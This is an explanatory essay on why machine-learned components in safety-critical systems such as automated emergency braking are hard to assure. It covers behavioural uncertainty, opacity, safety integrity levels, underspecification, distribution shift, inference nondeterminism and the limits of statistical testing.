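# Behavioural uncertainty in learned systems, and why people struggle to understand the reasons for AI decisions

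## What does safety engineering ask of a component that was trained and not programmed?

A learned component is a part of an engineered system that gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Learned components find pedestrians in images from car cameras, detect anomalies in inspection data from industrial plants and predict when machine parts will need maintenance. They are most useful where nobody knows how to write the rules, which also makes it harder to show that a system is safe. Engineers cannot say with confidence what a learned component will do on every input it may receive, a problem known as behavioural uncertainty. They also usually cannot determine why it produced a particular output, even with full access to the component, a problem known as opacity.

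Safety engineers work out how a system could hurt people and, before anyone relies on it, produce evidence that the remaining risk is tolerable. They developed their methods for relays, valves and hand-written code.

### How training sets the behaviour

A programmer can write a rule by hand that makes a car brake hard when the gap to an obstacle, divided by the speed at which the gap is closing, is under 1.5 seconds. Every part of that rule can be traced to a reason. At 20 metres per second, a car that slows by 8 metres per second every second needs 25 metres to stop. If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to engage, the car travels another 4 metres. Covering 29 metres at 20 metres per second takes 1.45 seconds, which the programmer rounded up to 1.5. (The figures are illustrative.) Anyone who reads the calculation can also see where the rule is wrong. At 30 metres per second the car needs a little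 over 2 seconds, so the threshold is too short for a motorway. An engineer can fix this by changing one line, and can work out the effects of the change on paper.

A learned component for the same task might take a camera image and return a number between 0 and 1, where anything above 0.5 means "brake". It calculates this number as $y = f(x, w)$, where $x$ is the image as a list of pixel values and $w$ is a list of numerical weights, often millions of them. In an artificial neural network, the most common design, the function multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, passes each sum through a simple non-linear step, and repeats this through many layers.

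The weights start out as random numbers, so the first outputs are useless. People collect images and label each one with the right answer, 1 for "brake" and 0 for "carry on". A training program feeds in an image labelled 1, and the network returns, say, 0.3. The program scores the miss with an error measure $L$, for instance the square of the difference, which here is 0.49. It then calculates, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, and moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it:

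$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$

The fraction is the rate at which the error changes with that weight, and $\eta$ is a small step size. Next time, the same image might give 0.31. The program goes through all the images many times, until the average error stops falling. In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) describe this as a heuristic search for the weights that minimise the error on the examples. They warn that the search can get stuck at a poor solution, and that the finished network may give wrong answers even on its training examples.

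People chose the examples, the labels, the shape of the network and the error measure, but a calculation produced the weights, so no one decided that a particular weight should be −0.037.

Real vehicles often combine trained and programmed components. The running example in Rueß and Burton's paper is an automated emergency brake in which a learned component maps the surroundings, including the positions and movements of nearby cars and cyclists, and a separate module chooses the manoeuvre. A hand-written braking rule in such a car relies on a network's estimate of the gap, so even a correct rule brakes at the wrong moment if the estimate is wrong.

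### What counts as safe enough

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as a car approaching a stopped lorry without braking. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance for engineers from the Institution of Engineering and Technology, a British professional body, takes this definition of risk from an international guide.

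A failure occurs when something does not meet its requirements, so it matters whether that thing is a component or the whole system. Rueß and Burton call a perception unit faulty when it misses its own specification, and use "failure" only when the whole system acts unsafely. A network that overlooks a cyclist in one video frame is faulty, but the car has not failed if the network detects the cyclist in the next frame, in time for the car to respond.

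Engineers address a hazard with a safety function, such as emergency braking, meant to bring the system into a safe state or keep it there. In *Functional Safety*, a course text at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Lundteigen (2026) uses "functional safety" to mean the safety that such active systems achieve when they rely on electrical, electronic or programmable technology. Safety as a whole means freedom from unacceptable risk, since risk never reaches zero.

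Rueß and Burton define the requirement for their emergency brake using $S$, the set of situations that engineers know to be safe. If the brake starts anywhere in $S$, it must leave the car in $S$, or $EB(S) \subseteq S$. Nobody can prove that the brake meets this requirement without knowing what the perception network will output in every scene that $S$ covers.

Verification checks that a system meets its stated requirements, and validation checks that those requirements were the right ones for the intended use. The braking rule above would pass verification against a requirement of "brake at 1.5 seconds" but fail validation for motorway driving. Evidence from both goes into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment.

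IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety, sets numerical targets for four safety integrity levels (SILs). Engineers assign a level to each safety function after analysing what would happen if that function failed. The software firm itemis notes that the level applies to the function, not the system as a whole. The target rates below combine figures from itemis and Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors.

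| Level | Function needed at most once a year: probability of dangerous failure per demand | Function needed more often: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

At SIL 1, a rarely needed function may fail at most once in 10 demands, and at SIL 4, at most once in 10,000. For a function in frequent use, SIL 1 allows one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about eleven years, and SIL 4 allows one per 100 million hours, or about eleven thousand years. The standard defines safety integrity as the probability that a system performs its safety functions "under all the stated conditions" (quoted in Johnson, *IEC 61508 (Definitions)*). Someone can state those conditions for a pressure valve, but no one has a complete list of them for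 a camera on a public road.

Checking a SIL 4 claim by testing alone would take eleven thousand years, so engineers rely on how they built the system. The IET notes that safety practice does not accept testing alone as sufficient for any real computer system, learned or not. Lundteigen writes that reliability calculations cannot always include systematic faults, the mistakes that people build into a design, so the standards require a disciplined development process to keep them out.

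### Where training breaks the trace

Until the 1980s, safety logic ran on electromechanical relays, and when programmable controllers arrived, many safety specialists doubted that they should be used for this purpose. Lundteigen lists their objections: software was less transparent than relay wiring and harder to verify, its faults could stay hidden until an unusual condition triggered them, and changes might introduce new faults. The same objections could be made to neural networks today. Industry responded with IEC 61508, a standard first published in 1998. For software, it mainly imposed order on development, so that an engineer can trace a program's behaviour back to a requirement, and the requirement back to a hazard.

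A central question in Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) is whether that answer can work a second time. The safety consultancy wrote the report for the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the UK's nuclear safety regulator. According to Adelard, conventional assurance starts from the premise that software failures are systematic. A program fails because somebody made a mistake, and it will fail the same way whenever the same conditions return. Four assumptions follow: people can read the design and see how each choice affects behaviour, trace that behaviour through review, find the faults by analysing and testing the parts, and remove or contain what they find. All four rely on a specification that gives the right behaviour for every input.

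With a learned component, the trace breaks both above and below the training data. Above the data, engineers can state the requirement only in broad terms, such as "identify humans within an image". Adelard observes that if anyone could state the correct output for every possible input, they could probably build the component without AI. The training data therefore serve as the specification. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) reaches the same conclusion and adds that such a specification will always be incomplete, because nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs.

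In a conventional project, a reviewer can compare the design documents and code with the specification. A learned component has weights instead, at the level below the training data. Adelard treats these weights as the component's derived "design", but a reviewer cannot check an individual weight against a requirement. When the component makes an error, attributing it to a particular weight or part of the model is often very difficult or even meaningless.

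Programmed and trained components differ most plainly in how they are repaired. An engineer who finds the 1.5-second threshold too short changes that line of code. If a network brakes for shadows, there is no such line to change, and the usual remedy is to add images of shadows and retrain it. Retraining can change any of the weights, so it can change the output for any input, including those the network used to get right. Adelard considers predicting these effects infeasible for all but the simplest models, and the developers have to repeat all their tests.

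Conventional specifications have gaps too. The IET gives the example of a safety function worded as "A vehicle shall not pass a red traffic light", which doesn't allow for a broken signal or a police officer waving traffic through. An ordinary program written to that specification will also do the wrong thing in these cases, but the IET points out that its behaviour can still be traced to the requirement. Engineers who find the car stuck at a broken signal can find the clause that left the case out. With a learned component, they may struggle to identify the missing case or explain what the system did. This is a good distinction, but the gap above the data is still partly an old problem made worse, while the gap below the data is new.

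Some conventional techniques still apply. The program that does the training is ordinary software, and the IET accepts that engineers can assure a learning algorithm against existing standards. Adelard adds that static analysis (examining code without running it) can still prove that the implementation will not crash. Neither technique checks the weights, which determine the component's behaviour.

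In the UK nuclear sector, a safety justification for a computer-based system has two legs: evidence of excellence at every stage of production, and independent assessment of the finished system. Both are weak for a learned component. Good practice in training is still unsettled, and following it would not remove faults stage by stage as it does in conventional development. Independent assessors can do little with a trained model except test it from outside. Adelard concludes that a learned component cannot at present reach the reliability of conventional software. It bases this on reasoning about how training works, not on a count of failures. A learned component could still qualify if it removes more risk than it adds, because British nuclear operators must reduce risk to as low as is reasonably practicable.

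The 61508 Association, an industry group, expects a third edition of the standard IEC 61508 in early 2027. The draft scope published by BSI, the British standards body, covers two classes of AI software, but one is covered only in combination with extra requirements from a companion specification.

### What "behavioural uncertainty" means

The IET uses "Behavioural uncertainties" as a section heading in its guidance but does not formally define the term there. It asks engineers to express the uncertainty as failure conditions and trace each one from the learned component to the software around it, then to the whole system, and finally to a hazard.

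Rueß and Burton come closer to defining the term. They write that a neural network is a deterministic function, yet its input-output behaviour is considerably uncertain because it is usually unclear how, and how far, the network generalises from its training examples. They blame the non-linear steps inside the network. That cannot be the whole explanation, since the hand-written braking rule is also non-linear (its output jumps at 1.5 seconds) and its behaviour is well understood. Their main point still holds. Behavioural uncertainty is what engineers do not know about the outputs a learned component will give on the inputs it will receive in use, and it can exist even if the component contains no randomness.

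The IET describes AI outputs as derived probabilistically, while Adelard says that a learned component, like any software, always gives the same output for the same input. These accounts only appear to conflict. Adelard explains that failures are systematic in principle, but engineers treat them as random because nobody can characterise the inputs that cause them. Even a fixed network with no randomness is therefore hard to predict. Prediction is harder still for systems that add a random draw when choosing an output, as some chatbots do, and for components that change because they keep learning in use.

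Discussions of AI and safety tend to conflate three questions: what will a component do, why did it do that, and is it safe? Behavioural uncertainty is the lack of an answer to the first question. Opacity is the lack of an answer to the second, which would give the factors and steps that actually produced a decision, stated so that a person could predict the effect of changing them. The component's safety depends on the whole system and its surroundings.

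A component can be predictable, explainable or safe without being all three. The 1.5-second rule takes one line to explain, and anyone can predict its output for any gap and speed, but at 30 metres per second it will still drive the car into the obstacle. A small network with ten on-off inputs has only 1,024 possible input combinations, so an engineer could test them all and know exactly what it will do without knowing why. A machine behind a guard that keeps people out of reach may be safe even if nobody can predict or explain its movements. The IET gives guarded machinery as a case where the benefits may well outweigh an occasional wrong decision. In its advice on hazards, it recommends keeping an AI's outputs within a safe boundary because the AI's rationale is difficult to understand.

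## Where does the uncertainty about a learned component's behaviour come from?

Uncertainty about what a learned component will do arises when engineers write its requirement, when they collect its data, while the training program runs, and after the component goes into use. In *Designing Safety Critical Software Systems to Manage Inherent Uncertainty*, Serban calls all of this "inherent uncertainty". But these sources have different mechanisms, so a remedy for one may not help with another.

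### Requirements and data

The written requirement for a network that detects pedestrians rarely settles whether a child on a scooter or a person pushing a bicycle counts, so whoever labels the training images decides. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people want from a system and what they manage to specify. They say the gap arises because the surroundings and the system itself are complex and unpredictable, and because engineers are handing decisions to a machine that lacks a person's understanding of the context. A simpler requirement can narrow the gap. For example, they suggest asking the network to detect every obstacle, human or not, so that nobody has to define a pedestrian.

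In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety researcher McDermid (2024) lists several factors in the crash, including a situation that the specification did not foresee, a safety driver who did not notice the system's failure, an incentive scheme that rewarded drivers for not intervening, and a weak safety culture. A hand-written program could have had the same gap in its specification.

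Normal operation produces few examples of the events that a safety function exists to handle, such as leaks in a plant, so the data have gaps. Adelard notes that engineers can add examples of leaks to the training data so that the network detects them more reliably. But the data then no longer match the plant's normal operation, which removes one of the reasons for trusting the test results.

Some labels will also be wrong. Burton and Herd warn that manual labelling can have a high error rate, and that the errors may affect some classes of input more than others. Suppose labellers overlook half of the cyclists in night-time images. The squared error from the braking example is lowest over images labelled half 1 and half 0 when the output is 0.5, so training pushes the network towards an uncertain output for cyclists at night. If the same people labelled the test images, the test will count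 many of the missed cyclists as correct answers. Computer-generated scenes come with correct labels, but they may differ from real streets in ways that affect the network's output.

Training data can also contain a clue that will be missing when the system is used. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. The ink was good evidence in the training images, since the doctors may have known things that the images did not show. But a network that helps make the diagnosis has to work before a doctor has marked the lesion.

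### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Even without misleading ink or wrong labels, the data may not be enough to determine what the network does. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can return many different models that score about equally well on held-out data, meaning examples set aside for testing. A braking network with only two inputs is enough to show the mechanism. The input $x_1$ is 1 if the vehicle ahead is growing quickly in the image and 0 if it is not. The input $x_2$ is 1 if that vehicle's brake lights are on and 0 if they are off. The output is

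$y = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$

and the car brakes if $y$ is above 0.5. In every training example the two inputs agree: both are 1 and the label is 1, or both are 0 and the label is 0. Any two weights that add up to 1 get every example right.

Which of these pairs of weights training produces depends on the random starting values. The error changes at the same rate with $w_1$ as with $w_2$, so each step moves both weights by the same amount, and the difference between them stays the same. Weights that start at 0.1 and 0.5 end at 0.3 and 0.7, while weights that start at 0.6 and 0 end at 0.8 and 0.2. Both networks score 100 per cent on any test whose examples resemble the training data. But if the car comes up behind a lorry with broken brake lights, $x_1$ is 1 and $x_2$ is 0. The first network then returns 0.3 and the car carries on, while the second returns 0.8 and the car brakes.

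D'Amour and colleagues looked for this effect in production-grade systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. They trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed (the number that fixes the starting weights and other random steps). The models had similar scores on ordinary tests. The researchers then ran stress tests, which use inputs designed to probe a particular behaviour. A stress test might compare results between groups of patients, add noise to images, or change one detail of an input and check whether the output changes when it should not.

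In every application the team examined, identically trained models behaved differently from one another under stress. If the only problem were a mismatch between the training data and the conditions of use, as with the surgical ink, the models should all have shown the same defects. This is strong evidence that a good test score does not determine behaviour outside the test. The results also suggest that engineers can push training towards better-behaved models without lowering the score, provided they know which behaviour to aim for.

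The idea was not entirely new in 2020, as other researchers had already studied sets of equally good models under the names "Rashomon sets" and "predictive multiplicity". In its 2026 report, Adelard warns that even the order in which the training data arrive can significantly affect the finished model. Adelard gives no measurements for this, but the two-weight example shows why such an effect is possible, since when several models fit the data equally well, something irrelevant to safety determines which one training produces.

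### Small changes in the input

The hand-written braking rule changes its output abruptly at one known place, 1.5 seconds, whereas a network can have abrupt changes that nobody has located. An edge case is an input at the limits of what a component should handle. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to cause an error. Rueß and Burton mention attacks that fool a network by changing a single pixel.

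Changes spread thinly over a whole image can have a large effect because so many pixels contribute. Suppose that one unit in a network adds up a million pixel values, each between 0 and 1, and that every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001. For an image unrelated to the weights, the sum will typically lie between −1 and 1. Now make each pixel lighter or darker by 0.004, about one grey level out of 256, always in the direction that raises the sum. The total change is 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.004, or 4. If the same small changes went in random directions, they would mostly cancel, and the sum would typically move by about 0.004. An attacker can choose the directions, while ordinary camera noise is very unlikely to hit on them. (The figures are illustrative.)

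*What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) attributes this sensitivity to non-linearity. Non-linearity also lets a suitable network with enough parameters approximate almost any relation between inputs and outputs, including one with sudden jumps. The sum above has no non-linear step, so the number of inputs must matter as well.

Defects are a concern even without deliberate attacks. Adelard reports that learned components have shown defects far from the expected edge cases and from the boundaries between classes. If a component classifies two similar images correctly, a tester cannot assume that it will also classify an image between them correctly.

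### What changes in use

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a component and the data it receives in use. The usual training and testing methods assume that future inputs will come from the same distribution as the examples. A new season or a new camera can break this assumption, and Adelard points out that an update to another component can too. Serban illustrates distribution shift with small perturbations of images, but the two problems are better treated separately, because an unaltered image of a snow-covered street may be very different from any training image.

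A shift in the mix of inputs can make a component less safe even if its answer to every individual input stays the same. Suppose a network misses an obstacle in 1 of every 10,000 clear scenes and 1 of every 100 snowy ones. In a test set where 1 per cent of scenes are snowy, it fails in about 2 scenes out of 10,000. During a winter where 30 per cent are snowy, the same network with the same weights fails in about 31 out of 10,000, which is about fifteen times as often.

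Engineers might respond by retraining the network on more snow, but the two-weight example shows how such a repair can spoil an answer that used to be right. The network with weights 0.3 and 0.7 failed to brake for the lorry with broken lights. If the engineers add that scene to the training data with the label 1, the only weights that fit all the examples are 1 and 0. The retrained network brakes for the lorry, but it no longer responds to brake lights. When a vehicle's lights come on before it starts growing in the image, the network now returns 0, where it previously returned 0.7 and braked. Burton and Herd therefore ask for evidence with each update that improving one property has not made another unacceptably worse.

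The component's own actions are a further source of uncertainty. A network that steers a car partly determines what its camera will record a second later, whereas one that labels stored photographs has no effect on which photograph comes next. If the car drifts slightly towards the kerb, the next image shows the road from an angle that may be rare in the training data, where a larger error is more likely. Other road users also respond to the car, and recorded images cannot show how they would have reacted if it had braked earlier. Rueß and Burton describe heavy traffic in which a self-driving car moves among human drivers and automated vehicles from other manufacturers, each following different norms. They point out that together these vehicles can form a temporary system that no single manufacturer controls.

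### Three kinds of uncertainty

Aleatory uncertainty comes from variation in the world that would remain however much anyone learned, such as the electronic noise in a camera at night. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge that more data or analysis could reduce, such as not knowing how a network responds to snow. Ontological uncertainty means that people lack the relevant concept, so they cannot estimate the probability of a situation they have not thought of. Burton and Herd write that a system cannot manage ontological uncertainty from within, and that resolving it takes someone outside with other knowledge of the system and its surroundings.

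The sources in this section sort roughly as follows.

| Source | Main kind of uncertainty | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete requirements | Ontological for situations nobody imagined, otherwise epistemic | Field experience, or a narrower use |
| Gaps and wrong labels | Epistemic, with an aleatory part where the image itself is ambiguous | More data, better checked |
| Many models with equal scores | Epistemic | Stress tests of the required behaviour |
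| Sharp changes in output | Epistemic | Analysis of the network around chosen inputs |
| Distribution shift | Epistemic for expected changes such as snow, ontological for new kinds of object | Checks on incoming data during use |
| Retraining | Epistemic | Repeating all the tests |
| Feedback from the component's actions | All three | Trials among real road users, within limits |

Most of the entries are epistemic because a network with fixed weights is a calculation, and anyone can find its output for a given input by running it. This makes the uncertainty reducible, but not necessarily to zero, because there can be too many possible inputs to test. For example, there are about $10^{24{,}082}$ possible grey images of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 levels.

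The table also shows why collecting more data helps only up to a point. Engineers will learn more about city streets from ten thousand more photographs of them, but the photographs will not remove camera noise and may contain no example of the object that nobody has thought of.

### How uncertainty weakens a safety argument

Burton and Herd call a system complex if its parts interact to produce behaviour that nobody could predict from the parts and their interactions alone. In their account, complexity creates uncertainty in the environment, in the sensors' observations of it, and in the technical system that acts on those observations. This uncertainty leads to two kinds of shortcoming, which they take from ISO 21448, a standard that covers dangerous behaviour in road vehicles when no part has broken. A specification insufficiency is a gap in the definition of safe behaviour. A performance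 insufficiency is a weakness in the technical system, such as an unpredictable response to unfamiliar inputs.

Both undermine the claim that a safety case has to support. Ideally, the claim would be a contract: for every input $i$ that satisfies the stated assumptions $A$, the output of the model $M$ satisfies a guarantee $G$, or

$A(i) \Rightarrow G(i, M(i))$

The guarantee might be that the component locates hazardous objects to within 20 centimetres. No realistic network will manage this every time, so Burton and Herd replace the contract with a probability:

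$P\big(G(i, M(i)) \mid A(i)\big) \geq AC$

Here $AC$ is the acceptance criterion, the success rate that society or a regulator would tolerate. The probability depends on how often each input occurs in use, which nobody knows exactly for a public road. Engineers instead calculate $\lambda_M$, the share of sampled inputs that fail, giving each input equal weight. Burton and Herd call the unknown difference between the estimated and actual failure rates the "assurance gap". In the snow example, the estimate was 2 in 10,000 and the winter rate was 31 in 10,000.

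More testing closes only part of this gap. To explain why, Burton and Herd borrow four levels of uncertainty from the economist Sheila Dow. Suppose engineers claim a network misses fewer than 1 pedestrian in 1,000, and in a test with 10,000 pedestrians it misses 5. Level 1 is the chance variation in such counts. Level 2 is uncertainty about how well the result supports the claim, usually expressed as a confidence interval. Here the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.2 misses per 1,000, so the claim might still be false. A test with 100,000 pedestrians and 50 misses would narrow the interval to between about 0.4 and 0.7, which would support the claim.

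Level 3 concerns whether the evidence is complete and relevant. If the test pedestrians all walked in daylight, testing ten times as many in daylight would not show how the component performs at night. Level 4 concerns the underlying structure, including whether the engineers know which features of pedestrians and streets affect the result. Burton and Herd argue that the numbers from levels 1 and 2 rest on judgements at levels 3 and 4, which become harder to express as numbers. Even a very precise failure rate can be misleading if those judgements are wrong.

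They look for weak points in the safety argument's stated context, its evidence, and the inference from the evidence to the claim. The context fails if the real streets differ from the assumed ones, and the evidence fails if the labels are wrong. The inference fails if a low miss rate does not lead to few collisions, perhaps because the misses occur mainly at close range. They propose restricting the conditions of use, gathering observations after release, and revising the argument or withdrawing the system if the argument's assumptions prove false. The work is theoretical, uses a pedestrian detector as its example, and does not measure how often safety arguments fail in these ways.

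### Why a repeatable network counts as random

Engineers treat a fixed network's failures as random because nobody can characterise the inputs that cause them. Burton and Herd do the same with their failure rate. The weights and the set of inputs that cause failures are both fixed, and the randomness comes from which inputs arrive.

This treatment can mislead anyone who also assumes that copies fail independently, as is often assumed for random hardware failures. If two valves each fail once in 1,000 demands, independently of each other, both will fail together about once in a million. If a network fails on one image in 1,000, two copies that receive the same images will also fail together on one in 1,000, because they fail on exactly the same inputs. Adelard considers using underspecification to make the copies differ, by training them slightly differently, for instance with the data in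 another order. The effect is unpredictable, however, and every version needs its own tests. Wrong data or a missing requirement would still affect all the copies.

Failures also cluster in time, because consecutive frames from a camera look almost the same. A coat that causes a miss in one frame will probably cause a miss in the next. If a network missed 1 frame in 1,000 at random, the chance of it missing three particular frames in a row would be about one in a billion, but the real chance is far higher.

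### Does the same input always give the same output?

Adelard claims that a learned component always gives the same answer to the same input, as part of an argument that such a component could check a human operator's decisions. This claim needs qualifying for language models.

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. For each possible next token $k$ it calculates a score $z_k$, which the software turns into a probability:

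$p_k = \dfrac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$

The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. The temperature $T$ controls how spread out they are. With two candidates that score 2 and 1, a temperature of 1 gives the higher-scoring one a 73 per cent chance, and a temperature of 0.5 gives it 88 per cent. Engineers who want repeatable answers set the temperature to 0, which by convention means always taking the highest-scoring token. This removes the deliberate randomness, so the claim about identical outputs should then hold.

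Hosted language models still give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature 0. A common explanation is that computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. A forum summary titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives the example that (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Graphics processors run many calculations at once, and if these finished in a different order each time, the totals could vary.

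The 2025 blog post behind that summary, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, shows that this explanation is incomplete. When its test code multiplies the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor, the results are identical to the last bit. The company traces the variation to other users of the service. A server processes requests in batches, and batch size depends on how busy the server is. Willison quotes the post's central finding that this changing load is the primary reason nearly all such services vary, and that it affects ordinary processors as well as graphics processors.

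Batch size can affect a model's answer because the software may split up its sums differently for different sizes, which changes the rounding. The effect on a token's score is tiny, but if two tokens are nearly tied, it can change which one ranks first. Every later token depends on the text before it, so the answers can then diverge completely. The forum summary reports that 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different answers. Suiche's *The hidden math bug that makes AI unpredictable* identifies the model as Qwen3-235B and reports that the answers agreed for the first 102 tokens.

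Thinking Machines removed this variation, although Suiche presents it as something that every language model inherits. After the company rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of the sums, all 1,000 runs gave the same answer. The new calculations were slower, with one test taking 42 seconds instead of 26.

Adelard's statement therefore holds for a network with fixed weights and no random draw, running the same calculations in the same order on the same hardware. A detector in a car that processes one frame at a time can meet these conditions. Moving the detector to a different processor may violate them, since Burton and Herd note that differences in numerical precision can affect performance. A plant operator who sends questions to a shared language-model service cannot rely on repeatable answers unless the provider has arranged for them, because the calculation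 depends on how many other people are using the server as well as on the question.

Run-time variation makes faults harder to reproduce and investigate. For a vehicle's perception network, it is a smaller problem than the others in this section, because a network can produce the same output every time it processes a scene and still miss a cyclist.

### Is the open environment the real cause?

Nolte and colleagues, from TU Braunschweig and companies including Mercedes-Benz and MAN, think engineers blame machine learning for too much. They respond to the safety researcher Philip Koopman's remark that machine learning "breaks the Vee", the V-shaped development process that pairs each stage of design with a stage of testing. They attribute much of the problem to the open environment. Developers cannot foresee every situation on a public road, whatever technology they use, and the group calls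 this the root cause of the difficulties in assuring automated driving in general.

In their example, a car drives past a row of parked vehicles as a pedestrian is about to step out from between two of them. If nobody specified that parked vehicles can hide people, the car may drive too fast to stop in time. A hand-written planner and a learned one would both have this fault. With a learned component, the omission also means that the training data will lack labels for hidden areas.

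The objection is right about several of the sources, since incomplete requirements, changing conditions and the reactions of other drivers would cause problems for a hand-written controller too. Nolte and colleagues accept that some problems are specific to AI, including opacity, abrupt changes in output and the adequacy of datasets. In *Closing the gaps*, Burton and McDermid (2023) name both the open environment and the use of AI as causes of uncertainty in assurance.

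AI-specific problems can remain even in a closed environment, so "root cause" is too strong if it implies otherwise. The two-weight network has only four possible combinations of inputs, yet chance still determines how the trained network responds to a lorry with broken lights. An engineer can find that fault by testing all four combinations, but cannot test every possible camera image, even in a factory with fixed lighting and a known list of parts. D'Amour and colleagues likewise found that underspecification can degrade behaviour even when the training task is well aligned with the intended use.

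The two causes tend to occur together. Rueß and Burton observe that complex, noisy inputs are often the reason for choosing machine learning, and that the learned component then adds uncertainty of its own. Nolte and colleagues recommend defining the operating domain and the required behaviour before choosing a technology, which is sensible for any vehicle, whether or not it uses machine learning. Fencing off a shuttle's route, for example, would rule out many unforeseen situations, but the engineers would still not know which of many equally high-scoring networks their training program had returned.

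## Can testing, mathematical proof or the component's own confidence remove the uncertainty?

Engineers can learn a good deal about a trained network by running it on thousands of inputs, using a verification tool to prove statements about it, or looking at the confidence scores that many networks return with their answers. For a task like finding pedestrians, though, none of these methods can currently show that a network meets the lower failure rates in the safety standards.

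### How many tests are enough?

Take a component that fails with probability $p$ on each trial. If the trials are independent, it gets through $n$ of them without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. To show at 95 per cent confidence that the true failure probability is below $p$, engineers need enough trials that a component exactly as bad as $p$ would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing them all:

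$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \dfrac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \dfrac{3}{p}$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly −3, and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. For a rarely needed function, SIL 4 begins at a limit of 1 in 10,000. The formula then gives 29,956 trials, or about 30,000, which a well-funded team could run.

For a function in constant use, the same reasoning with a failure rate of $\lambda$ per hour gives $e^{-\lambda t} = 0.05$, so $t \approx 3/\lambda$. SIL 3 allows at most one dangerous failure per 10 million hours. Demonstrating that rate takes 30 million hours without a failure, or about 3,400 years. A thousand copies running day and night would need almost three and a half years, and the software would have to stay unchanged throughout.

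Aircraft have to meet a much stricter target. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain that no catastrophic failure should occur in the whole life of all aircraft of one type. Those aircraft make between 100 million and a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, so the target is a failure rate of about $10^{-9}$ per hour. They estimate that the necessary test would take a billion hours, or around 115,000 years, even with a weaker standard than 95 per cent confidence. Their rule is that after $n$ hours without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of getting through another $n$ hours is about one half.

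One target considered for self-driving cars is one death per billion miles, roughly a tenth of the American rate. To show that cars meet this target, the $3/p$ rule requires three billion miles without a death. A thousand cars averaging 30 miles per hour around the clock would take more than eleven years to cover that distance.

In the simple model used here, a single failure during the test raises the requirement from about 30,000 trials to about 47,000. Bloomfield and Rushby call the number of tests needed after a failure astronomical, which is too strong for this model. But engineers who see a failure will usually want to retrain the network, and then the count starts again from zero.

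### The classic argument

The problem is older than modern machine learning. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) concluded that no available method could confirm that a complex program met the most demanding reliability targets. They did not think the targets were absurd, noting that even at $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

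Finding and fixing faults as they appear does not avoid the need for very long tests. Littlewood and Strigini give test data from a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures, the testers had run it for 6,380 units of time, and the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures, they had run it for 74,364 units, and the estimate had risen to 1,054. Testing time had grown almost twelvefold, but reliability had grown less than fourfold. This is probably because faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so later fixes remove rarer faults and improve reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

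A fix can also add a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini argue that engineers need another long run without failures before they can be confident that the fix hasn't done so. This problem is worse for a learned component, because retraining can change any of its outputs.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating SIL 4 software, although another part of the standard states that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

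Regulators do certify aircraft, because the manufacturers' engineers examine the design as well as testing it. Bloomfield and Rushby combine the two kinds of evidence. If a review of the design leaves engineers 95 per cent confident that a program contains no faults, then $n$ hours without a failure support a prediction of about $10n$ more. The remaining 5 per cent is the chance that the program has faults and fails at some unknown rate. Whatever that rate is, after $n$ hours without a failure, the chance of one in the next $10n$ hours is under 4 per cent. Most of this confidence comes from the design review, since the chance was at most 5 per cent before anyone ran the program.

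The engineers can also start with a few aircraft. For the first year, they might need confidence in only 100,000 hours of operation, which takes 10,000 hours of testing. A first year without failures then supports confidence in a larger fleet in the second. Koopman objects that this exposes early users to more risk. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, but consider it acceptable if the risk is tolerable at every stage.

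This reduction in testing depends on prior confidence in the design, which requires understanding the design. Bloomfield and Rushby think that understanding is infeasible for a learned component, because developers arrive at its behaviour by experiment. All the evidence for the claim then has to come from the test hours.

### What the arithmetic assumes

The $3/p$ rule assumes that trials are independent, test conditions match those in use, the component does not change, and somebody can tell a pass from a failure.

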